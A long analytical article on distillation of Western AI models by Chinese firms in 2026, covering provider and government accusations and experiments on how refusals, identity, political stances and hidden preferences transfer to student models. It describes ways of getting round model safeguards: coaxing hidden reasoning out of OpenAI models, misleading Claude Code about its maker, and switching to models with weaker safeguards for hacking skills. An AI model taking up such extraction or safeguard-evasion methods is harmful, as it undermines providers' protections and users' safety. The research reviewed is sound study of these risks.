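o1 is the obvious candidate for R1's teacher, but it rejected about nine times as many plain questions as R1 did, and under jailbreaks the two models behaved almost like opposites. DeepSeek's researchers attribute much of o1's high rejection rate to a risk control system separate from the model, and R1 rejected 87.3% of the jailbroken questions once they added their own. The comparison also can't exclude the possibility that R1 picked up a weaker tendency to refuse from o1 and lost it in DeepSeek's later training. But if R1 did learn its reasoning from o1, it did not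 keep o1's readiness to refuse. DeepSeek describes harmlessness training that used 12,000 questions, with the answers scored by a reward model DeepSeek had trained itself.

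## Account records and government accusations in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic began publishing the number of Claude queries it had traced to individual companies. OpenAI has not published an equivalent figure for DeepSeek. The US government later made its own accusations. Most of these claims rest on account records that only the providers hold, so outsiders can check the claims for consistency but can't verify them.

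### Anthropic's first counts

Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from three Chinese developers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax focused on coding and tool use, in which a model operates other software. Moonshot focused on these and on data analysis, image understanding and multi-step reasoning. DeepSeek focused on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers, and it also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions to pass censorship.

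Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies reached it through resellers. To find out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata, the technical details sent with each prompt. In some cases, other providers had seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts, which shared payment methods, to specific researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

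If Anthropic describes these records accurately, they are good evidence that people at the three companies violated Claude's terms of use. But Anthropic published none of the records, and the one prompt it printed only approximates the real ones. It is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which any customer might make. Anthropic found it suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

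The purpose of the queries is less certain, especially for DeepSeek. A team running a 1,000-question test on Claude ten times a week would send 150,000 prompts in 15 weeks. Developers also use strong models to grade test answers, so the grading tasks don't necessarily mean that Claude served as a reward model. However, Anthropic saw prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind an already completed answer, which a test wouldn't require.

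Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. As part of that argument, it wrote that their progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Account records can't establish this, because they don't show how good the Chinese models would have been without those capabilities.

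### Google, the White House and the letter about Alibaba

Google's threat intelligence team had reported distillation attempts against Gemini earlier that February. In one campaign, it counted more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini expose its reasoning. Google did not publicly name the company responsible, so its report adds little to the case against Chinese developers in particular.

On April 23, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to federal agencies that mostly China-based actors were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract capabilities from American models, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. He promised to share intelligence with US companies.

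Kratsios also warned that distillation can strip away guardrails that keep a model's outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. "Strip away" is slightly misleading, since a student model never had the teacher's guardrails and can only fail to learn them. Anthropic and OpenAI have similarly warned that they expect safeguards to get lost in distillation.

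In a letter that Reuters saw in June, Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of running the largest distillation campaign it knew of, according to Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives the figures as 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, aimed at reasoning, software engineering and long tasks. SCSP favours stronger protection for American models, but it says the figures are Anthropic's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them.

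### Customers' conversations as training material

Anthropic gave much higher counts in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026):

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
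| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The Alibaba figure overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added together. DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was 12 million exchanges, about 80 times the total of 150,000 that Anthropic had reported for it in February. Ordinary testing is a poor explanation for a count that large, though it might explain the February total.

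The source of the prompts matters more for alignment than the higher counts do. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude.

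Saved customer conversations could pass on more of Claude's manner and refusals than the coding tasks in the February disclosure. Prompts that a developer writes to collect working code rarely provoke refusals, while customers ask about anything, including their health, politics and weapons. ShareGPT conversations had the same advantage in 2023. The size of the difference depends on the mix of customer conversations, which included some coding because DeepSeek picked out customers who were using coding tools. Anthropic describes one Kimi customer who wanted surveillance footage of a single person analysed, but doesn't say whether Claude declined. It also gives no overall refusal rate, which would be one of the most useful figures for judging whether refusals could have transferred.

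The forwarding also complicates the identity tests. If Moonshot passed a question on to Claude, a user who asked "Kimi" for its name could get a truthful answer from Claude. The name "Claude" in a reply from Moonshot's own service during that period therefore isn't necessarily evidence of how Kimi was trained. Forwarding can't explain the same answer from a copy of Kimi that a user downloaded and ran. It is also a doubtful explanation for the MATS results on Kimi K3, because K3 didn't write like Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Moonshot forwarded most requests to Claude Opus, a larger model that the researchers didn't compare.

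### The September advisory

On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development.

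The agencies list some targets that are more closely related to alignment than coding is. DeepSeek's targets include question answering, creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities", and Alibaba's include customer service dialogue. An assistant's manner is most visible in such conversations, so a student model trained on the replies would probably adopt some of it.

They also report that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, the saved replies might have named MiniMax as the maker, leaving no wrong name to find later. MiniMax-M2.5 nevertheless claimed a false identity more often than any other model in *STEMMA*.

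Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before the earliest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Only older OpenAI models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, were available in time to train the original versions.

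The agencies' claim about Kimi K3 also goes further than Anthropic's report from the same month. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Anthropic says Moonshot's requests went mostly to Opus models. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, apparently Zhipu's, and says Zhipu gave up on Fable. Anthropic's report therefore doesn't confirm the agencies' claim, but the agencies may know something Anthropic didn't publish, or Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from a reseller.

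It is unclear how independent the advisory is. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory draws on industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts and repeats the detail about MiniMax switching models within 24 hours. SecureWorld also points out that the agencies infer that the Chinese government was aware of the campaigns but present no direct evidence.

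### OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot

On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract reasoning that it normally hides, with activity going back to the first week of July. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to Moonshot but did not offer hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

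Still, the accusation fits the earlier finding that Kimi K3's hidden reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models more than Claude's. But outsiders were already testing K3 by July 17, and two weeks is very little time to collect reasoning, train on it and release a model. Any effect on K3 more likely came from earlier collection, and what Moonshot gathered in July would show up in a later model.

### Replies from China and doubts elsewhere

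China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day, calling the allegations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a common and essentially neutral technique that US companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The foreign ministry had rejected the White House memo in similar terms in April.

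The ministry is right that American developers train on Chinese models' outputs, as the Allen Institute did for OLMo 3. But the US side mostly concedes that distillation is legitimate. It objects to fraudulent accounts and breaches of terms, which the ministry's reply doesn't address in any detail. The Global Times also complained that the advisory contained no evidence, which is fair criticism of the public version, since it makes specific assertions without including the records behind them.

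None of the six Chinese companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment on it, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to questions about the September counts, according to a Reuters report in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Their silence isn't an admission, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reasons to keep quiet.

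Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, defended the industry. Chen and Zhang report that he told the Global Times in June that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime of training on transcripts of Claude conversations bought from data vendors.

Some researchers were also sceptical when US officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that they pointed to a lack of evidence and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations. Their objection about evidence was stronger in July than after Anthropic's September report. The innovations are weak evidence against the accusation, because a company can design a better model and also train it on Claude's answers.

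### How much training data the counts could supply

Alpaca had 52,000 training examples, and DeepSeek reported about 800,000 for R1's main round of fine-tuning. Here is how the exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure compare:

| Company | Exchanges | Relative to Alpaca's set | Relative to R1's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 2.9 times | 0.19 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 65 times | 4.3 times |
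| MiniMax | 13 million | 250 times | 16 times |

The number of exchanges can overstate the number of training examples, however. In coding work, a model writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and each step can be a separate exchange. If each task took 50 exchanges and the developer kept only the half of the tasks where the code finally worked, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would yield 130,000 examples and DeepSeek's 150,000 would yield 1,500. Exchanges in which Claude only graded an answer would each yield a score and perhaps a short explanation.

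Even after such losses, the larger campaigns could supply an entire fine-tuning set, and MiniMax had far more than the few thousand examples that can change a model's manner. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

The type of text matters as well as the amount. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and that those given exact reasoning traces did better than those given summaries. A small collection of full traces could therefore be more useful to a developer than a large collection of ordinary answers.

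These exchanges couldn't replace pretraining, so a company that distills Claude still has to build or download a capable base model first. At 1,000 tokens each, MiniMax's exchanges would come to 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3's base model. Even the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would come to only about 1%.

High volume doesn't guarantee many refusals in the training data either, because a developer that wants working code would probably delete them along with other failed attempts. If Claude declined one request in 1,000, then before any were deleted, DeepSeek's exchanges would include 150 refusals and MiniMax's would include 13,000, about as many as all the prompts OpenAI used to fine-tune InstructGPT.

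### Access, prompts and training

A provider can see each prompt, who sent it and its model's reply, but it normally can't see which replies a developer kept, how the developer edited them, or what else went into the training set. Anthropic nevertheless states as fact that Alibaba used Claude transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The exchanges it counted from May to July can't have shaped the original Qwen3.5 Plus, because outsiders were already testing that model in March. Anthropic may have earlier records, but it doesn't explain how it connected the transcripts to particular versions.

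Anthropic reports that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor the training runs. Anthropic's records could therefore cover some of the training itself. Unlike a count of exchanges, they could show that someone trained a model on Claude's text, but they wouldn't show what the finished model had learned from it.

The counts probably also include work unrelated to training data. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build internal infrastructure, and that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Deciding which company was behind an exchange, and whether it was an attempt to copy Claude or ordinary use, takes judgment that outsiders can't check.

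Most of the named targets were coding, tool use and reasoning, so these records are mainly evidence about capability transfer. Of Claude's other traits, its manner is the most likely to have transferred, because Claude explains its code in its own style. Zhipu and Xiaomi also had Claude grade answers, which could have passed on some of its preferences, though Anthropic doesn't report any grading for harmlessness. Political positions would rarely come up in such tasks, apart from the sensitive questions that DeepSeek had Claude rewrite.

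At least one company actively avoided safety refusals. Zhipu wanted hacking skills for its GLM models and first tried to get them from Claude Fable. When Fable's safeguards interfered, Zhipu employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic observed that they switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A developer that chooses its teacher model this way will collect fewer refusals than an ordinary customer asking the same questions.

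## Experiments on what a student model takes from its teacher

Researchers can measure what a student model learns by choosing a teacher, training the student themselves and testing it before and after. Most of these experiments used small open models and far less text than the Chinese companies are accused of collecting, so they are only a rough guide to what happened at Moonshot or Alibaba.

### Manner and knowledge

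In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a cheap student model could nearly match ChatGPT, as many developers believed in early 2023. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA base models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. They compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's, and also compared two sets of ChatGPT's own answers to the same questions.

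| Measure | LLaMA before training | LLaMA after 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

On most of these measures, the student's answers were almost as similar to ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's were to each other. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

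Training on the conversations did not improve the student's factual knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20% on a test of factual questions before the training and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the crowd workers had mistaken a confident manner for accuracy. When the researchers trained the same model on 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT, it scored 27%. The student improved at what the training text covered, and the general conversations contained few questions of that kind.

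The pessimism about capability has not held up well, though the finding about manner has held up better. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) reports that the small models DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples from R1 performed comparably to GPT-4o and o1-mini on math and coding tests.

Gudibande and colleagues also found that the students produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. They gave the models opening text that tends to lead to offensive continuations, and the students learned to decline to continue it, much as ChatGPT did. This is early evidence that some of ChatGPT's caution transferred along with its style. However, declining to finish an offensive sentence is a mild form of caution, and the test did not include requests for help with dangerous tasks.

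### Safety refusals

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to transfer refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini to three small open assistants. They sent o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned the assistants on its answers. They then tested the assistants on 3,150 other prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

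All three students gave more unsafe answers than before. The rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama. The teacher's rate was 3.1%. Repeated training runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's was small enough to be due to chance.

Part of the problem seems to be that o1-mini didn't always simply refuse. A model that sorted o1-mini's answers classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which deal carefully with a sensitive subject such as controversial history. A small student could learn from the boundary answers to engage with such subjects without learning where o1-mini would stop. When Zhang and colleagues trained again without these answers, the damage shrank, and in some cases the student became safer than it had been at the start.

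The student models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the new training may also have overwritten some of what they had learned. Their scores on school math problems fell too, by 5 to 8 percentage points, although none of the new text was meant to affect math.

Training on harmless text can have the same effect. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger assistants into smaller ones from the same families, using a set of ordinary instructions. They also trained students on the reference answers that came with the instructions, without a teacher model. This table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench:

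| Student and test | Before training | After reference answers only | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

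Budathoki and colleagues stress that distillation weakened the students' refusals, but in several cases training without a teacher weakened them about as much (middle column). Much of the loss therefore probably comes from any training that rewards a model only for being helpful. The clearest exception is Llama on HarmBench, where distillation weakened refusals much more than training without a teacher did.

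The format of the training text also affected compliance. The figures above are for students trained in the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Gemma complied with 51.4% of the SORRY-Bench requests when distilled in this format, but only 19.2% when distilled without the markers. A company making a chatbot would normally use the chat format, which did more damage.

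In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a student model only on a teacher's harmless answers. The student responded unsafely to 86% of test prompts, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student's untuned base model.

A student can learn more about safety if it trains on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students trained this way still showed a gap in safety from their teachers, and a bigger or more capable teacher did not reliably leave a smaller gap. Sampling several answers to the same prompt turned up safer ones, so the students had learned some safe responses but did not give them consistently. A poor choice of teacher could also make a student less capable in general. One Qwen student lost about half its general usefulness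 after learning from a much smaller model.

These results support Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings that safeguards tend to get lost in distillation, but most of the students were assistants that already refused harmful requests and so had safeguards to lose. Gudibande and colleagues started from base models with almost no habit of refusing, and their students became more cautious. A Chinese developer that fine-tunes its own base model on Claude's answers is closer to the second case, at least if it keeps Claude's refusals in the training data. It will usually add its own safety training afterwards, which none of these experiments did.

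### Learning a name from everyday answers

Names transfer more easily than refusals. In the July 2026 identity experiment mentioned earlier, students learned names from everyday answers that contained none. The 1,000 requests came from a public dataset that includes human-written answers, which the researchers used as a control. They trained separate students on the answers of six models, then asked each student 22 questions about its identity eight times each, without a system prompt, for a total of 176 answers per student.

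One student, the base model OLMo-3-32B, called itself GPT in 25.6% of its answers before any fine-tuning. After training on the human answers, it did so in 45.5%, although no GPT model had written any of that text. Part of the increase came from the model naming an AI system more often, since it had often named none before training. After training on GPT-4o's answers, the figure was 70.5%.

Claude's answers had a much larger effect. OLMo called itself Claude in 2.8% of its answers after training on the human-written text, 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, and 54.0% after training on Claude Sonnet 5's.

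The researchers think the base model had already learned from its pretraining data to connect names with writing styles. OLMo 3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. Among other base models, those with more recent training data generally showed larger effects, which fits this explanation. The explanation also fits the weak effect of GPT-5.5's answers on OLMo, because GPT-5.5 writes less like the ChatGPT text common on the web.

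To check whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Claude Sonnet 4's answers as a caveman might say them, without headings or other formatting. For example, a list of places by country became sentences like "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro." They then trained three assistants on the rewritten text, choosing the ones that had reacted most strongly to the original. The rewriting removed nearly all of the effect in two of them, but DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 of its original 66 percentage points, so the content of the answers must have influenced it as well.

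The researchers trained each student once, with one random seed, so another run with the same data could have given somewhat different numbers. Random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain a jump from 2.8% to 52.8%, but it could explain smaller differences between models.

### How much a claimed name is worth as evidence

These figures make it possible to estimate how strongly a false name points to distillation. The relevant number is the likelihood ratio, which is how often a model gives the name if it trained on the suspected teacher's text, divided by how often it gives the name if it didn't. For OLMo, with the human answers as the alternative, the ratios are

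GPT: 70.5% / 45.5% ≈ 1.5

Claude: 52.8% / 2.8% ≈ 19

Multiplying the odds of distillation by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an OLMo model was trained on the suspected teacher's answers. If the model identifies itself as GPT, the chance rises only to about 28%, but if it identifies itself as Claude, the chance rises to about 82%. The difference comes from how often the model gives each name without distillation. OLMo calls itself GPT almost half the time after training on human text, so that answer is weak evidence of distillation.

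Neither ratio applies directly to a released model such as Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V3, mainly because the lower number in each ratio depends on the model's pretraining data. Moonshot says Kimi K2.5's pretraining data included a lot of text about Claude. If a model pretrained on such data called itself Claude 20% of the time without distillation and 52.8% of the time with it, the ratio would be 2.6 instead of 19.

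The upper number can also change. OLMo trained only on Claude's answers, but a company would mix them with text from many other sources and would probably teach the model its own name. Training on Claude's answers hardly changed Nvidia's Nemotron assistants, which had already been through post-training.

The Claude ratio of 19 is also imprecise, because the control's 2.8% represents only five of 176 answers. With ten, the ratio would have been about 9. Asking a model the same question twice also doesn't justify multiplying by 19 each time, because answers from one model aren't independent evidence about its training.

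The version a model names is even weaker evidence of its teacher. Most of the students that adopted the teacher's family name gave an older, better-known version instead of their teacher's, so a model that identifies itself as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" may have been trained on the outputs of a later Claude.

### Political positions and the topic of the training text

A student model can start calling itself Claude without adopting Claude's political views. The team that ran the identity experiment also trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B assistant on Claude Sonnet 4's everyday answers. The model then called itself Claude in 40.3% of its answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human-written answers. The team also asked the Claude-trained model 20 questions on subjects politically sensitive in China, five times each.

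The Claude-tuned version of Qwen did not take on Claude's positions. All five of its answers about Taiwan called the island an inalienable part of China, as Beijing does. Claude Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested", and GPT-4o also avoided taking a side. Across the 20 questions, the two Western models almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, while every fine-tuned version of Qwen asserted it much more often.

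Other researchers have changed a model's political answers with a fairly small amount of text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, further pretrained Meta's Llama 2 on Chinese newspaper articles that the government had scripted. They then gave the model ordinary English-language post-training and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's, where 50% would mean no difference.

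The percentage measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, but some answers changed a lot. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democratic country whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

The topic of the training text is the most obvious explanation for the two experiments' different results. Claude's everyday answers presumably said very little about Taiwan or the Communist Party, whereas the newspaper articles discussed Chinese politics directly. But Waight and colleagues also used more than six times as many examples, and Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese text before. Qwen already had a firm position on Taiwan, presumably because Alibaba had trained it to have one. It may be easier to give a model a new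 opinion than to change one its developer has trained into it.

Waight and colleagues also ran comparisons that help to separate these explanations. They trained other copies of Llama 2 on the same number of documents from two other sources. One was Chinese news that the state controlled but had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date. The other was a random sample of Chinese web pages. All three sets of documents made the model more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Since the two sets of news covered the same topics, the stance of the text must matter as well as its subject.

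Naseh and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how the topics of the training examples affect what a student learns. They collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored, either by refusing or by giving a stock answer in praise of China. They then put the same prompts to six Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. These students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. The students had learned R1's way of reasoning without its censorship, probably because few of the training examples dealt with Chinese politics.

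In one of the rare exceptions, a student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 when asked about Tiananmen Square, then refused to answer. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have got into the training data.

Naseh and colleagues then tested this idea on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant model. They trained it on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With ten of these answers, the student censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Its scores on math and science tests barely changed. When they replaced all ten censored answers with the same refusal, the rate was 98.5%, perhaps because a single repeated sentence is easier to learn.

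The planted fingerprints described earlier suggested that a few dozen examples in a thousand might be enough to transfer a refusal. This experiment is better evidence for that because the trait was an actual refusal or evasion. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese topics, so the training text doesn't have to cover every question, though it seems to need some examples from the same general area.

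Together, these results suggest that a Chinese model trained on Claude's code would not become more open about Taiwan. Training on Claude's answers about Taiwan might make it more open, but none of these experiments tested that. Naseh and colleagues pushed a Chinese model further towards Beijing's line, which may be easier than pushing it the other way.

### Subliminal learning

In some experiments, a student model has picked up a trait from its teacher through text with no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They asked whether removing every mention of a trait from the training data would stop the student from acquiring it.

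*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats. When they ask for its favourite animal after training, it may say "cat" far more often than before. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an owl-loving teacher answered one list with "654, 823, 571, 298, 436", numbers that would not suggest owls to a reader.

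Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let d be the change in weights that made the teacher love owls, and let J describe how small changes in weights alter the model's outputs on the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training reduces the squared difference, its first step changes the student's weights by

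s = η Jᵀ J d

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

s · d = η ‖J d‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change and usually moves slightly towards it. This holds whatever the prompts are about. The teacher's change has no counterpart in the weights of a student with a different base model, so the argument gives no reason to expect transfer in that case.

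The experiments mostly fit this account. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), an Allen Institute OLMo model and a Qwen model each trained on number lists written by a version of the other that preferred cats, dogs or tigers. None of these preferences clearly transferred. For example, Qwen named the cat as its favourite 2.0% of the time before training on the cat-preferring OLMo's numbers and 1.2% afterwards.

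*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in words, and its accuracy reached 97.6%. They then trained a copy of the original Qwen on this teacher's answers to unrelated everyday instructions, and the copy's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 points. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family, trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, no better than the 9.8% it had scored before the training.

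Later work has found some transfer between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students under different settings and counted how many showed a stronger preference than every control. These are their results for number lists:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
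|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo models | 14% | 2.5 points |

The last row shows that transfer can occur without a shared base model. But transfer between the two families was much rarer and weaker, and the median covers only the students that beat the controls. Tang and colleagues also used models far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

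Transfer between model families has been stronger when the teacher wrote ordinary language instead of numbers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Draganov and colleagues gave a teacher a preference, such as for the United Kingdom, and had it answer the instructions from Alpaca. They removed every answer that mentioned the target and had an AI judge look for subtler signs. Students from other model families still acquired the preference. Later researchers found that people and AI judges could often tell from the remaining answers what the teacher favoured. The filter had evidently missed some hints, so this kind of transfer doesn't need a hidden link between the models' weights.

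Transfer also depends on how the developer trains the student. Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning was a side effect of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. They found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues corrected part of this by tuning the learning rate separately for each add-on size. The smallest add-on then worked best. A student trained that way on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights. With far more data, though, training the whole model also transferred the preference.

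Nief and colleagues also found that the effect is fragile. One Qwen student that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when its system prompt was the same as in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

The need for a shared base model is a serious obstacle to transfer from Western to Chinese companies. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, Claude and GPT-4o don't share one with Qwen, Kimi or DeepSeek. A preference of Claude's would therefore be unlikely to reach Qwen through code or math that showed no sign of it. It could more plausibly spread through the wording of ordinary answers, as in Draganov and colleagues' experiment. But their teacher was instructed to hold its preference, and the preferences Claude shows without such instructions may be much weaker.

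Once a trait has reached a Chinese company's own model, there is less of an obstacle to its spreading to the company's other models. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and reused some of V3's training data for R1. If V3 had picked up a habit from ChatGPT's text, conditions would have been much better for passing it from V3 to R1 than from ChatGPT to V3, even if DeepSeek had removed every visible trace of ChatGPT before training R1.

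## Safety behaviour and censorship in released Chinese models

A released chatbot has been through all of its developer's training, including any safety training and political censorship. Outsiders can't retrain it without the Western text, so they compare its behaviour with that of Western models. In these comparisons, Chinese models answer many moral questions as Americans would, but handle questions about Chinese politics in ways they are unlikely to have learned from ChatGPT or Claude.

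### Telling a model that it is Claude

The MATS researchers counted stock phrases in Kimi K3's answers as part of a larger experiment in July 2026. They tested three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Qwen3-235B) and four American ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, and the open models Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B). They added one line to the system prompt that gave the model a name, such as "You are Claude", and checked whether its behaviour changed.

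A Chinese model trained on a lot of Claude's text might have learned Claude as a separate character, and using the name could then bring out Claude's behaviour. If the model had learned only the name, it would call itself Claude and otherwise act as before. Claude's text could also have blended into the model's ordinary manner, so that it would behave like Claude with or without the name.

The researchers told models to use borrowed names, and in 29 of 38 combinations of model and name, the model did so at least 90% of the time. Kimi K3 had sometimes called itself Claude unprompted, but it did so in only five of ten answers when told to.

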